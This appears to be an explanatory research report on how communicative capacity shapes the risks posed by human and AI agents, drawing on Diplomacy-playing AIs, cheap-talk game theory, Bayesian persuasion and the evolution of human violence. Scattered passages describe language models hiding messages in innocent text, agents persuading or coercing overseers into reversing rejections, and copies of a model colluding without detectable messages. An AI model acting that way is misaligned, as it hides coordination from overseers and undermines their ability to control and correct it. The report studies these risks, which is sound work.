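# Communicative capacity as a factor in the risks posed by intelligent agents, human and artificial

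## What communicative capacity is and how it could make an agent dangerous

Communicative capacity is how well an agent can send, receive and use messages. It covers what the agent can express, how fast, to how many others, and how well it fits its messages to the audience. People have suspected for centuries that this ability, as well as intelligence, explains much of the harm humans do to one another. They now suspect the same could be true of AI systems, because companies build these systems out of language models (programs that learn to write and converse from vast amounts of text) and let them talk to people and to other programs.

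Suppose two agents plan equally well, learn equally fast and pursue the same goals, but only one can exchange messages with others. The silent agent can still do damage by breaking or stealing whatever it can reach, but it cannot hire an accomplice, make a threat, talk a guard into opening a door, or ask a chemist which of two recipes works. How much of the total danger comes from being able to do these things?

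An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, whether a person, an animal or a program. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes many steps to complete a task, such as booking a trip or repairing software. An agent's threat profile describes what kinds of harm it could do, how, and under what conditions. A telephone fraudster may take the same sum from a pensioner as a burglar would, but the fraudster needs her to be home to answer the phone, while the burglar wants her out of the house. Communication may therefore change an agent's threat profile without making the agent more dangerous overall.

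### Whether cleverness and talk come apart

The comparison makes sense only if an agent can be clever without language, which seems possible for human adults. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some of these patients have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. In brain scans, the regions that handle language respond strongly to sentences but not to reasoning tasks without words.

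Evidence from other patients suggests that reasoning may depend on language. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, report that patients with worse aphasia also do worse on complex reasoning tests such as Raven's Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles. A large stroke may well damage both abilities, so the correlation does not prove that reasoning depends on language, and the patients who reason well without language are hard to reconcile with that idea. But someone who loses language at sixty has already had sixty years of learning from other people, so part of what looks like private intelligence came through communication.

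With AI systems, researchers can run the comparison more directly by switching the messages off. The board game Diplomacy suits this because it can be played with or without negotiation. In the full game, seven players command European powers, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, plays this version in ordinary English. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had copies of Cicero play each other 180 times, and in each game they let three of the seven copies send messages and kept four silent. Players score by holding territories called supply centers. The most useful form of talk, messages reduced to game moves, added about 0.2 supply centers, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

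Taken at face value, this result means that talk added almost nothing to what Cicero could do, but Cicero was not very persuasive. In 24 further games that included people, its suggestions changed a human player's plans 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other humans. Removing messages makes little difference to an agent that persuades poorly. Cicero is also an old system by now, and winning a board game is not the same as doing harm.

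An agent that cannot send messages can still communicate through its actions. Meta built a second program, Diplodocus, for the gunboat variant, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a recollection of it by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into the home territory of Zijlstra's Austria, which looked like an act of war. It then built fleets and kept giving his units support that served no tactical purpose, which he read as an offer of partnership. He began to cooperate and left himself a little open, and the program immediately launched a crippling attack. The moves served as a channel, meaning any medium through which one agent's output can reach another, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. An experimenter who wants an agent that cannot communicate has to close such channels too.

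### The parts of the capacity

Communicative capacity has at least five parts, and an agent can be strong in one and weak in another. Expressiveness is the range of things an agent can convey. Throughput is the rate at which it produces or exchanges content, for example in words per minute. Reach is how many others receive its messages. Fidelity is how much of a message's wording and meaning reaches the recipient intact. Audience modelling is skill at working out what a listener already believes and wants, and choosing the message to suit.

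| | Chess program | Chimpanzee | Person | Present-day language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Legal moves, perhaps a numerical score | Hundreds of call sequences | Open-ended | Open-ended, in many languages and in code |
| Throughput | One move a turn | A few calls at a time | Roughly 150 spoken words a minute | Faster than people can read, in many conversations at once |
| Reach | The opponent | Animals within earshot or sight | A crowd unaided, millions through media | All its users at once |
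| Fidelity | Exact | Depends heavily on context | Good face to face, poor in retelling | Exact when software copies the text |
| Audience modelling | Little or none | Some | Strong but uneven | Weak in 2022, much stronger since |

*Utterance evolution* (Crockford, Wittig and Girard‐Buttoz, 2026) reports that about one in three utterances by an adult chimpanzee is a sequence of different calls, and that most call types combine with most others. Of the 16 two-call combinations tested for meaning so far, 11 clearly differ in meaning from the separate calls. Chimpanzees also seem to call with the aim of changing what others know, which no ordinary chess program does, however well it plays. But nobody has conclusively shown any nonhuman animal putting three or more meanings into one utterance, and a plan of attack that specifies who goes where and when needs at least three.

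A language model differs from a person less in expressiveness than in throughput and reach. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, reports that Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that originated at Microsoft, gained 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. According to its developers, its conversations averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine when people text each other. A chatbot can reach as many people as a broadcaster and still adapt its words to each of them. A broadcaster has to send everyone the same message, and a canvasser who adapts it to each household can cover only one street in an evening.

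### Three routes from communication to harm

The most familiar route is coordination, in which agents fit their actions together so that the joint result differs from what each would achieve alone. Rival firms that want to raise prices face a collective action problem, in which a group gains if its members contribute, but each member gains by leaving the effort to others. All the firms profit if they all keep prices high, but each profits more by quietly undercutting the rest. Suppose their managers meet and agree on a price. The price becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Their promises are still cheap talk, messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff, and game theorists have worked out when such messages should sway a rational listener. If the scheme holds, it is collusion, meaning cooperation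 among agents that benefits them at the expense of outsiders or against the rules set for them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks compiled from earlier research, includes a machine counterpart, in which advanced language models pass one another messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. Incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026 made worries about coordination among machines more concrete.

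Persuasion is changing what others believe, want or do by communicating with them. Persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgment is manipulation, as when a swindler poses as a bank clerk and gets a customer to transfer her savings. Persuasion does not require a plan. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and *Artificial Influence* counts this as persuasion even though Google had never intended the chatbot to convince him.

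Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion in Diplomacy by having players enter their planned moves before any talking began. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the move appeared in the player's final orders but had not been in the plan. More recent systems look considerably more capable than Cicero. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, placed agents built on leading language models in five realistic test environments. In those with an overseer who could approve or reject, every model they tested managed to turn rejections into approvals. They list persuasion, deception and coercion as separate means. This report uses "persuasion" more broadly to cover all three, since a lie or a threat also uses a message to change what somebody does.

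The pooling of knowledge is easier to overlook, because the dangerous party may only be receiving information. A bomb-maker who follows a printed recipe draws on the work of chemists he has never met. A language model draws on other people's work from the start, since its training text comes from millions of writers. An AI agent that has found a way into a computer system could send the method to a thousand others in seconds. Most pooling is harmless. Dharna and colleagues note, for example, that human Go players have improved by studying the moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. However, an agent that can read but not write can still draw on others' knowledge, even though it is largely unable to coordinate or persuade. The risks that remain therefore depend on whether its incoming or outgoing communication is blocked.

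### Hobbes on speech, bees and ants

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described much of this in *Leviathan*, his 1651 treatise on government. In the chapter *Of Speech*, he ranks speech above writing and printing among human inventions. Without it, he writes, there would have been "neither Common-wealth, nor Society, nor Contract, nor Peace", any more than among lions, bears and wolves. People use speech to record what they have found out, to teach and advise one another, to make their intentions known so that they can get each other's help, and to amuse themselves. Teaching pools knowledge, and mutual help is a form of coordination. Hobbes also lists four corresponding abuses: recording thoughts wrongly, deceiving others with metaphors, lying about one's intentions, and using words to hurt.

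In chapter 17, Hobbes turns to the harm language can do. Bees and ants live together peaceably without speech or government, and he asks why mankind cannot do the same. One of his answers is that these creatures can make their desires known to each other by voice, but lack "that art of words" by which some men present good "in the likeness of evil", and evil in the likeness of good, "discontenting men and troubling their peace at their pleasure". He is blunter in an earlier book, *De Cive*, where he writes that "the tongue of man is a trumpet of warre, and sedition". His example is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, whose eloquence was said to have thrown all Greece into confusion.

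Language is only one of six differences that Hobbes finds between people and bees. People also compete for honour, measure their own good against their neighbours', and think they are fitter to govern than their rulers. They take offence even when they have suffered no damage, and they hold together only by agreement, whereas bees do so by nature. Because there are so many differences, we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the trouble is due to speech.

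Hobbes would also have objected to the two equally clever agents. He says that a man born deaf and without speech could see by looking at a triangle that its angles add up to two right angles, but would have to start again with the next triangle because he has no words for remembering the general rule. On that view, an agent that loses speech also loses much of its intelligence. The aphasia cases are evidence against this view, at least for adults who had language before the aphasia.

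### Three rival hypotheses

If the agents that communicate best also turned out to do the most harm, one explanation would be that communication itself adds danger. An agent of fixed intelligence should then do more harm when it can communicate than when it can't. A sceptic would answer that intelligent agents tend to communicate well, so communication only reveals an intelligence that is dangerous anyway, and silencing such an agent would hide the danger without removing much of it. The Cicero result somewhat supports the sceptic, but it covers only one game and one agent that communicates poorly.

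Communication may instead mostly reduce danger, because rivals who can talk can bargain instead of fighting, and an overseer can question an agent that can answer. Hobbes doubted that talk alone could keep the peace, since covenants "without the sword, are but words". Some experiments with language models suggest that talk alone can help. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that interaction between two models became more stable when each sent one short, non-binding sentence before every move. The models play, for instance, two nations in a relationship with no announced end.

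*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compared two language models, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2, which each played 20 games of Diplomacy as France. o3 led by 3.1 points without negotiation, but by only 0.65 points with it, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. The promises o3 made in negotiation may have held it back, or Kimi-K2 may have gained from being able to talk.

The effect of communicative capacity may depend on the kind of harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to cooperate, and *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that clear communication standards can make this less likely. It predicts no similar benefit for conflict and collusion, which arise because the agents involved gain from them. A better communication channel may make collusion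 easier.

It also matters who is talking to whom. Communication can be within-group, among members of one side, or between-group, between rival sides. A radio network linking the units of one army and a telephone line between two hostile capitals both raise communicative capacity, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect on the number of deaths.

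## What game theory predicts about talk, coordination and persuasion

Game theory studies situations in which one agent's best choice depends on what others choose. Agents who coordinate or persuade one another are constantly in such situations, so the theory should predict how much communicative capacity matters. Its predictions depend mostly on how closely the interests of speaker and listener align, and hardly at all on how well anyone speaks.

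### Two hunters and a stag

Artemis and Calliope must each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch hares alone. Farrell and Rabin (1996) tell this story in *Cheap Talk*, with payoffs that the game theorist Robert Aumann used in 1990. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
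| Artemis hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunts stag, because she has no competition. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player would want to switch alone. This game has two, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first.

Suppose Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then brings Artemis 9p on average. Hunting hare brings 8p + 7(1 − p), which simplifies to 7 + p. Stag is at least as good when 9p ≥ 7 + p, which means p is at least 7/8. If Artemis has no idea what Calliope will do and treats both choices as equally likely, hunting stag brings her 4.5 on average and hunting hare brings 7.5.

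Coordination gets harder as the group grows. If a hunt needed ten people, and one deserter left the rest with nothing, each hunter would have to be 7/8 sure that all nine others would turn up. If the others decided independently, he would have to think each of them about 98.5% likely to turn up.

Aumann argued that if Artemis promises the night before to hunt stag, Calliope learns nothing from the promise. A hare hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 if she doesn't, so Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she herself intends, and would make the same promise if she were planning to hunt hare. Calliope can work this out. If she was 60% sure of Artemis before they spoke, she should be 60% sure afterwards, which is well short of the 7/8 she needs to hunt stag herself. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing, because if Artemis expects Calliope to believe it, she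 has good reason to keep her word, since she would get 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting hare. It is not self-signalling, because she would want Calliope to believe it even when it is false.

John Harsanyi, who with Reinhard Selten had developed a theory of how rational players choose between equilibria, was persuaded by the argument. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) recounts that in 1995 he decided to stop counting mutual benefit as a reason for selecting an equilibrium and to consider only risk, which here favors hunting hare. Farrell and Rabin accepted that the objection had force but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate.

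Farrell had earlier suggested that whether Calliope can trust what Artemis says depends on when Artemis decides what to hunt. If Artemis has already set her hare traps, she has a motive to mislead. If she speaks first and decides afterwards, she takes into account what she has led Calliope to expect, and stag is then her best choice. Schlag and Vida (2015) have since modelled talk about future plans and talk about past actions separately. Charness's experiments with people mostly favour talk, while the results in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) are closer to Aumann's view.

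The prediction is clearer in other games. Two colleagues who only want to eat at the same restaurant can agree on one in a sentence, since neither gains by lying. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk should achieve nothing. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two people work on a joint project. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each player gets one point more by slacking whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard is neither self-committing nor self-signalling.

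Price-fixing is a prisoner's dilemma if firms compete only once, but they usually compete repeatedly. If they care enough about future profits, it is an equilibrium for each firm to restrict output until the other cheats, and then return to ordinary competition permanently. The game then resembles the stag hunt. Aumann's objection also applies, because a firm that plans to cheat still wants its rival to restrict output. Farrell and Rabin do not conclude that invitations to collude are harmless, and they note that competition law discourages such conversations between rivals. Talk may therefore be more dangerous among agents that expect to deal with one another repeatedly than among strangers who meet once.

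More talk does not always help, even for the people talking. A couple may want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. If only one of them can speak, that person names a choice and the other follows. If both speak at once and each names a favourite, they still have no agreement. With enough rounds of talk they can usually agree, but the arguing may use up much of the gain.

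### Why a public announcement does more than private messages

The hunters could hear each other, but the generals in the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray formulated in 1978, can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. The two generals are on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, and whichever attacks alone will lose. General A sends a message to attack at dawn. He won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A won't attack without it. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

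In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) give a short proof that no number of messages can guarantee a joint attack if messages can be lost. Suppose a plan guarantees a joint attack after some number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost, so the message is unnecessary. The same reasoning eliminates each earlier message in turn, until B must attack without ever having heard of the plan.

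The generals lack common knowledge of the plan. B learns of it when the first message arrives, and A learns that B knows when the acknowledgement arrives. Each delivery adds at most one such level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many. *Common knowledge revisited* shows that under any procedure that never lets a general attack alone, neither general ever attacks.

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the problem into the electronic mail game. Two players each choose to act boldly or safely, and only the first player sees whether conditions are good for boldness. If they are, her computer automatically sends the second player a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Suppose conditions are good with probability 0.4 and each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. In good conditions, each player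 gets 1 if both are bold, a player who is bold alone loses 2, and a player who stays safe gets 0.

A second player who receives no message should play safe, because it's over 99% likely that conditions are bad. If the first player has sent a message and received no confirmation, either her message got lost, which has a probability of 1%, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has a probability of 0.99%. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case the second player is playing safe. She would be risking 2 to win 1 at slightly worse than even odds, so she should play safe too. A second player who has received one message but no reply to his own faces the same odds about her. The argument repeats at every later step, so both players should play safe even after a thousand confirmations.

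*Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on this game, finds that the conclusion still holds under more realistic timing. It also holds with more than two players who meet publicly, as long as they never all meet at once.

Most people would not behave like this, and Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that this would not make them irrational. A general who has received his fourth message can reason that the other has already received three, that any sensible person would attack after three, and that he should therefore attack as well. The mathematical argument rules this out only by assuming that the generals have common knowledge of their rationality. People can be rational without having this common knowledge, and Lederman shows that two rational generals who lack it can attack after finitely many messages.

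Computer scientists get around this problem in another way, by accepting a small risk of failure. In a method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch, the generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R. One general first rolls an R-sided die and includes the result in his messages. Each general counts the levels of "he knows that I know" he has reached, and attacks if his count is at least as high as the roll. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if the die lands on one particular number. The probability of this is 1/R, or 1% with 100 rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, proved that no method can do better. The enemy must not be able to learn the roll, or he could choose which messengers to capture so that the generals disagree.

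The generals would have had no difficulty coordinating if they had been standing in the same field. Halpern and Moses explain why with a puzzle about muddy children. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks whether either can prove that she is muddy, and both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has reasoned that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time.

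Without the announcement, the first "no" would have carried no information, and the children could have kept saying it forever. Telling each child privately would not have helped either. The announcement works because each child hears it and sees the other hear it. Reaching many people is not enough, since someone can send a million people the same private message and leave each of them wondering who else received it.

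*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes an intermediate case, in which two players can still coordinate on the bold action if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough. Whether the players are informed in the same way seems to matter more than how many messages they exchange.

### Uprisings as stag hunts

An uprising resembles a stag hunt with thousands of players, because a citizen who joins may help bring down the government if many others join, but may go to prison if few do. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime that falls only if enough people take part. Citizens don't know exactly how strong the regime is, and it can use propaganda to look stronger, which they know it does.

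Edmond finds that better information can help either a regime or the citizens trying to overthrow it. If citizens receive the same number of signals but each becomes precise enough, the regime is harder to overthrow. If the number of signals grows, and the regime's costs of manipulating them grow too, the regime is easier to overthrow, unless it has strong economies of scale in controlling information. Which side a new medium helps could therefore depend on how many owners the regime would have to bribe.

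*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2026) adds an opposition leader who can also influence what citizens believe. It starts from a version without propaganda, in which each citizen has only a private, somewhat inaccurate impression of the regime's strength. Let c be the cost of joining as a share of what success is worth, and let α be the share of committed partisans, who attack whatever happens. The paper's two equations together imply that the regime falls if the share of the population whose attack it can withstand is below α + (1 − α)(1 − c). With c at 0.4 and no partisans, the limit is 60%. With 10% partisans, it rises to 64%.

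That rule does not depend on how accurate the citizens' private information is. A more accurate impression tells a citizen more about the regime, but leaves her as unsure as before whether her neighbours are more or less optimistic than she is. A message that everyone knows everyone else has heard would reduce that uncertainty. Rumours that circulate widely enough can serve as such a public signal in place of an official broadcast, as *The Power of Whispers* argues in its own model of revolution.

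In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model, the regime and the opposition can both spend money on messages. Neither does when the regime is very strong or very weak, since the outcome is already clear. When the regime is on the verge of collapse, it stops paying for propaganda while the opposition keeps paying. The model may overstate the power of propaganda because its citizens, unlike those in Edmond's model, take what they hear at face value.

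### How much a biased speaker can convey

The generals and the hunters want broadly similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and would like the listener to be slightly wrong about it. They proved that the speaker will report only a range that contains the truth, however precisely she knows it.

Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with Sally, who is applying for a job at a company, Rayco. Rayco will pay her more if it thinks she is more able, but it will also demand more of her, so she wants to exaggerate only a little. Suppose her ability, t, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Rayco wants its estimate to equal t, and Sally wants it to equal t + b, where b is her bias and is known to both. Each loses the square of the distance between the estimate and the value they want.

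Sally can't credibly state her exact ability. If Rayco believed her, she would add b, and if Rayco subtracted b to correct for this, she would add 2b. But suppose Rayco recognises only a few broad claims and responds to each with the midpoint of the range it covers. If Sally's ability is at the boundary between two ranges, she must be indifferent between the two claims, so her preferred estimate, which is b above her ability, must be halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. For N ranges to fit between 0 and 1, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1.

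With b at 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three distinct messages are possible. The lowest range has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 2/15, and the next is 0.2 longer, so the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. Someone of ability 0.4 would like Rayco to believe 0.45. The middle claim produces an estimate of 0.3, and the top claim produces 0.73. The middle estimate is closer to 0.45, so she tells the truth, since the only exaggeration available would raise Rayco's estimate too far.

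These three vague claims reduce Rayco's expected squared error by about four-fifths compared with hearing nothing. With a bias of 0.01, Sally can credibly make seven distinct claims. With a bias of 1/4 or more, she can make none, and Rayco should ignore whatever she says.

With a bias of 0.05, Sally can convey no more in six languages than she could with three distinct signals. Greater fidelity may even hurt, since *Noisy talk* shows that in this same example a little noise in the channel can leave both sides better off for almost every level of bias. Roughly, a listener who knows that a message may be garbled reacts to it less strongly, which makes exaggeration less tempting.

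Rayco could also ask several people. Lu (2017) finds that a listener still can't learn the whole truth from several biased speakers if the result has to hold when the speakers observe the facts with some error. Consulting speakers whose biases are small and point in opposite directions does help.

The listener's protection depends on knowing b, the gap between the speaker's interests and the listener's. A swindler who poses as a bank clerk defeats this protection by making his victim believe that their interests coincide. Crawford and Sobel's result does not cover this trick, because their model assumes that the listener knows what the speaker wants.

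### Persuading a rational judge

A speaker can do better by controlling what evidence exists. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

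If the prosecutor presents nothing, the judge always acquits. If he finds out and reports the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. But he can choose how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call. Suppose he designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so the evidence incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works. When the evidence is incriminating, she concludes that the chance of guilt is one half and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

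Nobody has lied to the judge, and each of her decisions is correct by her own standard. But the investigation has benefited only the prosecutor. The judge would otherwise have let 30 guilty people go, and she now convicts 30 innocent people instead, which she considers equally bad.

The prosecutor can win only so many convictions, because a rational listener's beliefs must average out to what she believed beforehand. In the example, the judge puts the chance of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages 0.3. The highest conviction rate he can reach is therefore the prior probability of guilt divided by the judge's threshold, up to 100%. If she required 90% certainty, he could get convictions at most a third of the time. If only one defendant in a hundred were guilty, the original 50% threshold would limit him to 2%. A persuader facing rational listeners does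 best with claims they already find fairly plausible, or with decisions for which they need little proof.

The prosecutor also has to know the judge's threshold for conviction. If he designs his investigation for a judge who needs a 50% probability of guilt and she actually needs 60%, she acquits everyone. Had he guessed correctly, she would have convicted in half of all cases. Of the five parts of communicative capacity, audience modelling most directly improves the persuader's results in this theory.

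To persuade a rational judge, the prosecutor must also give up the freedom to lie by committing in advance to report whatever the investigation finds. If he could drop an unwelcome result, the judge would expect him to claim incriminating evidence every time. His claims would then be cheap talk, and his bias is too large for cheap talk to convey any information.

Governments face a version of the prosecutor's problem. In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, a ruler chooses how free to let the press be, knowing that informed citizens may protest against him or to restore him after a palace coup. Rulers in this model tolerate a freer press when citizens already think badly of them, because the rulers then have less to lose from the truth.

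### Coordinating without talking

Agents can sometimes act together without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling posed the problem of two people who had agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where. The most common answer at the time was Grand Central Station, at noon. The station was a better meeting place than many others only because each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such solutions focal points.

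Farrell and Rabin think economists have made too much of focal points. In their example, a town has three good restaurants and a poor but famous one by the railway station. Two people who can't talk may both go to the famous one and get a payoff of 1 each, when a single sentence would have let them meet at a good one and get 3 each. A focal point is seldom the best solution, because it existed before the problem did. They add that small groups of people usually can talk.

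Focal points depend on shared background. Halpern and Moses, following the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, note that people can have common knowledge because they belong to the same community. For example, the meaning of a red light is common knowledge among licensed drivers. Computers can have common knowledge in a similar way if someone puts the same information into each machine before it joins the network. Two copies of one language model share far more background than two New Yorkers do, because they learned from the same text in the same way.

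Copies may be able to cooperate where focal points are not enough. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma about effort are exact copies in exactly the same situation, and both know it. They will reason the same way and make the same choice. That rules out the payoffs of 8 and 5, which require different choices, and leaves 7 each if both work hard or 6 each if both slack. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that rational players who recognise that they reason alike should therefore cooperate.

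The philosopher David Lewis had taken the other side in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He argued that one prisoner's choice does not cause the other's, so slacking brings one point more whatever the copy does, and thinking alike is no reason to give up that point. Philosophers still disagree about this. Hofstadter's argument for hard work doesn't require perfect copies. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability q, hard work brings 7q + 5(1 − q) points on average and slacking brings 6q + 8(1 − q), so hard work is better when q is above 3/4.

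If Hofstadter is right, copies of an agent can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where cheap talk is useless. Cutting every channel between them would not rule out collusion, and an overseer watching for suspicious messages would find none. In some experiments, pricing algorithms have also kept prices high without exchanging messages, though they learned to do so through repeated play.

Copies of a language model can't always coordinate just by reasoning alike. They rarely face identical situations, because each has a different conversation in front of it, and most systems add some randomness to what the model writes. Identical reasoning also gets in the way when a plan needs agents to do different things. If two exact copies have to guard two identical doors, one each, both will choose the same door unless something distinguishes them, such as a number or a message. Coordination doesn't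 always require communication, but communication is hard to replace when a plan has several roles or when circumstances change after the agents have separated.

### What the models take for granted

Most of these results assume that people share a language and treat its words as meaningful, but the mathematics does not require this. Agranov points out in *Communication in Games* that adding cheap talk to a game may create new equilibria, but there is always one in which everybody ignores what everybody says. Farrell and Rabin find that outcome absurd when both people speak English, and they rule it out by assumption. For the same reason, a round of conversation before a coordination game does not by itself make coordination the only prediction. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, tries to solve this problem by including common knowledge of the language in the model. The theory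 can often show which outcomes talk makes possible, but not how often they will occur.

These models also assume that players know what they want and that nothing anyone says changes it. The eloquence that worried Hobbes changes people's wishes as well as their beliefs about the facts. A model in which Sally's preferences stay fixed and Rayco only estimates her ability cannot represent a recruiter who makes a young man want to die for a cause. The judge, too, is assumed to always remember how the investigation worked and to keep doing the arithmetic. Such models exclude manipulation that bypasses judgment, so limits like the 60% conviction rate apply only to persuasion that leaves judgment intact.

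These games also leave out throughput. A speaker sends one message or takes part in a short exchange, at no cost, and the modeller fixes the number of listeners. The equations are the same for a pamphleteer and a program holding a million conversations at once, except where a modeller like Edmond introduces a cost of sending signals.

Better coordination raises the payoffs of two colluding firms just as it raises those of two hunters, because payoffs count only what the players gain or lose and leave out the firms' customers. Estimating the harm would require knowing how much outsiders lose and how often the players would have coordinated without talking.

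## Language and collective violence in human evolution

Humans are the only animals with full language, and no other vertebrate fights on a comparable scale. At the Battle of the Somme in 1916, millions of soldiers fought for months and killed or injured roughly a million people. In *Violent Cousins*, a comparison of human and chimpanzee fighting, Wilson and Glowacki (2017) find that among other animals, only some social insects fight battles with similar numbers. Language may be part of the reason. The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks language first allowed weak men to kill strong ones safely.

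### A plot against a bully

*Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) considers how subordinates could kill an alpha male, who keeps his top rank in the group by beating his rivals in fights. Several subordinates together could overpower him, but whoever moves first may end up facing him alone. If they can talk, they can agree beforehand on who the victim is, who will take part and how they will do it. They can then strike before he can gather allies, and kill even the most intimidating fighter at little risk to themselves.

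Agreement also protects the killers afterwards. In hunter-gatherer societies, the group most often picks an executioner, typically one of the victim's relatives, who ambushes and kills him. If a man kills without the community's approval, others may see him as the next danger and kill him too.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm had already argued that executions shaped human morality. A coalition that can kill the strongest man can kill anyone, including people who are merely selfish or troublesome, so everyone has reason to share and conform. Over thousands of generations, natural selection would then favour people with milder tempers. Wrangham calls the result self-domestication, which he defines as a reduced tendency towards reactive aggression. This is violence in immediate response to a threat or provocation. He cites an estimate that one-on-one fights are a hundred to a thousand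 times rarer among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos. Humans remain very good at proactive aggression, which is planned. If Wrangham is right, language led to fewer brawls and more executions, and it's unclear whether it made people more dangerous overall.

Boehm believed that chimpanzees also single out bullies and kill them. Wrangham reviewed the 13 severe attacks Boehm had collected in which chimpanzees ganged up on an adult male of their own group, and he saw little sign of planning. Observers saw five of the attacks begin, and in four of those the victim had approached his attackers. Alpha males were the victims in only three attacks and were more often among the attackers. Whenever observers could tell who led the attack, the leader was already the alpha or became the alpha afterwards.

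The attack that looks most like a plot happened in Tanzania in 2011. An alpha male chimpanzee called Pimu was grooming a rival when, for no obvious reason, he bit the rival's hand, and a noisy fight broke out. Nine minutes later, four other males arrived and attacked Pimu, who was already wounded. Two males tried to defend him, but he died after more than two hours of intermittent attacks, and the leader of the four replaced him as alpha. The four seem to have heard the fight and taken the opportunity to attack.

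Thirteen is a small number of cases, and three are known only from their aftermath. Some researchers also think that chimpanzees communicate more about joint action than Wrangham allows. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* objects to theorists who dismiss the calls chimpanzees make during group hunts as mere excitement. But nobody has shown that chimpanzees can tell one another which companion to attack.

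### Dating the change

Wrangham dates the start of self-domestication to about 300,000 years ago. The earliest fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from roughly 315,000 years ago, mark the start of a trend towards shorter faces, smaller molars, lighter bodies and smaller differences between the sexes. Archaeologists use the same features to tell domesticated animals from wild ones. The genetic evidence concerns neural crest cells, which help build the face in the embryo and probably affect temperament. The gene BAZ1B is less active in modern humans than in Neanderthals, which makes these cells form and migrate more slowly. Researchers have found changes in related genes in domesticated cats, dogs and horses.

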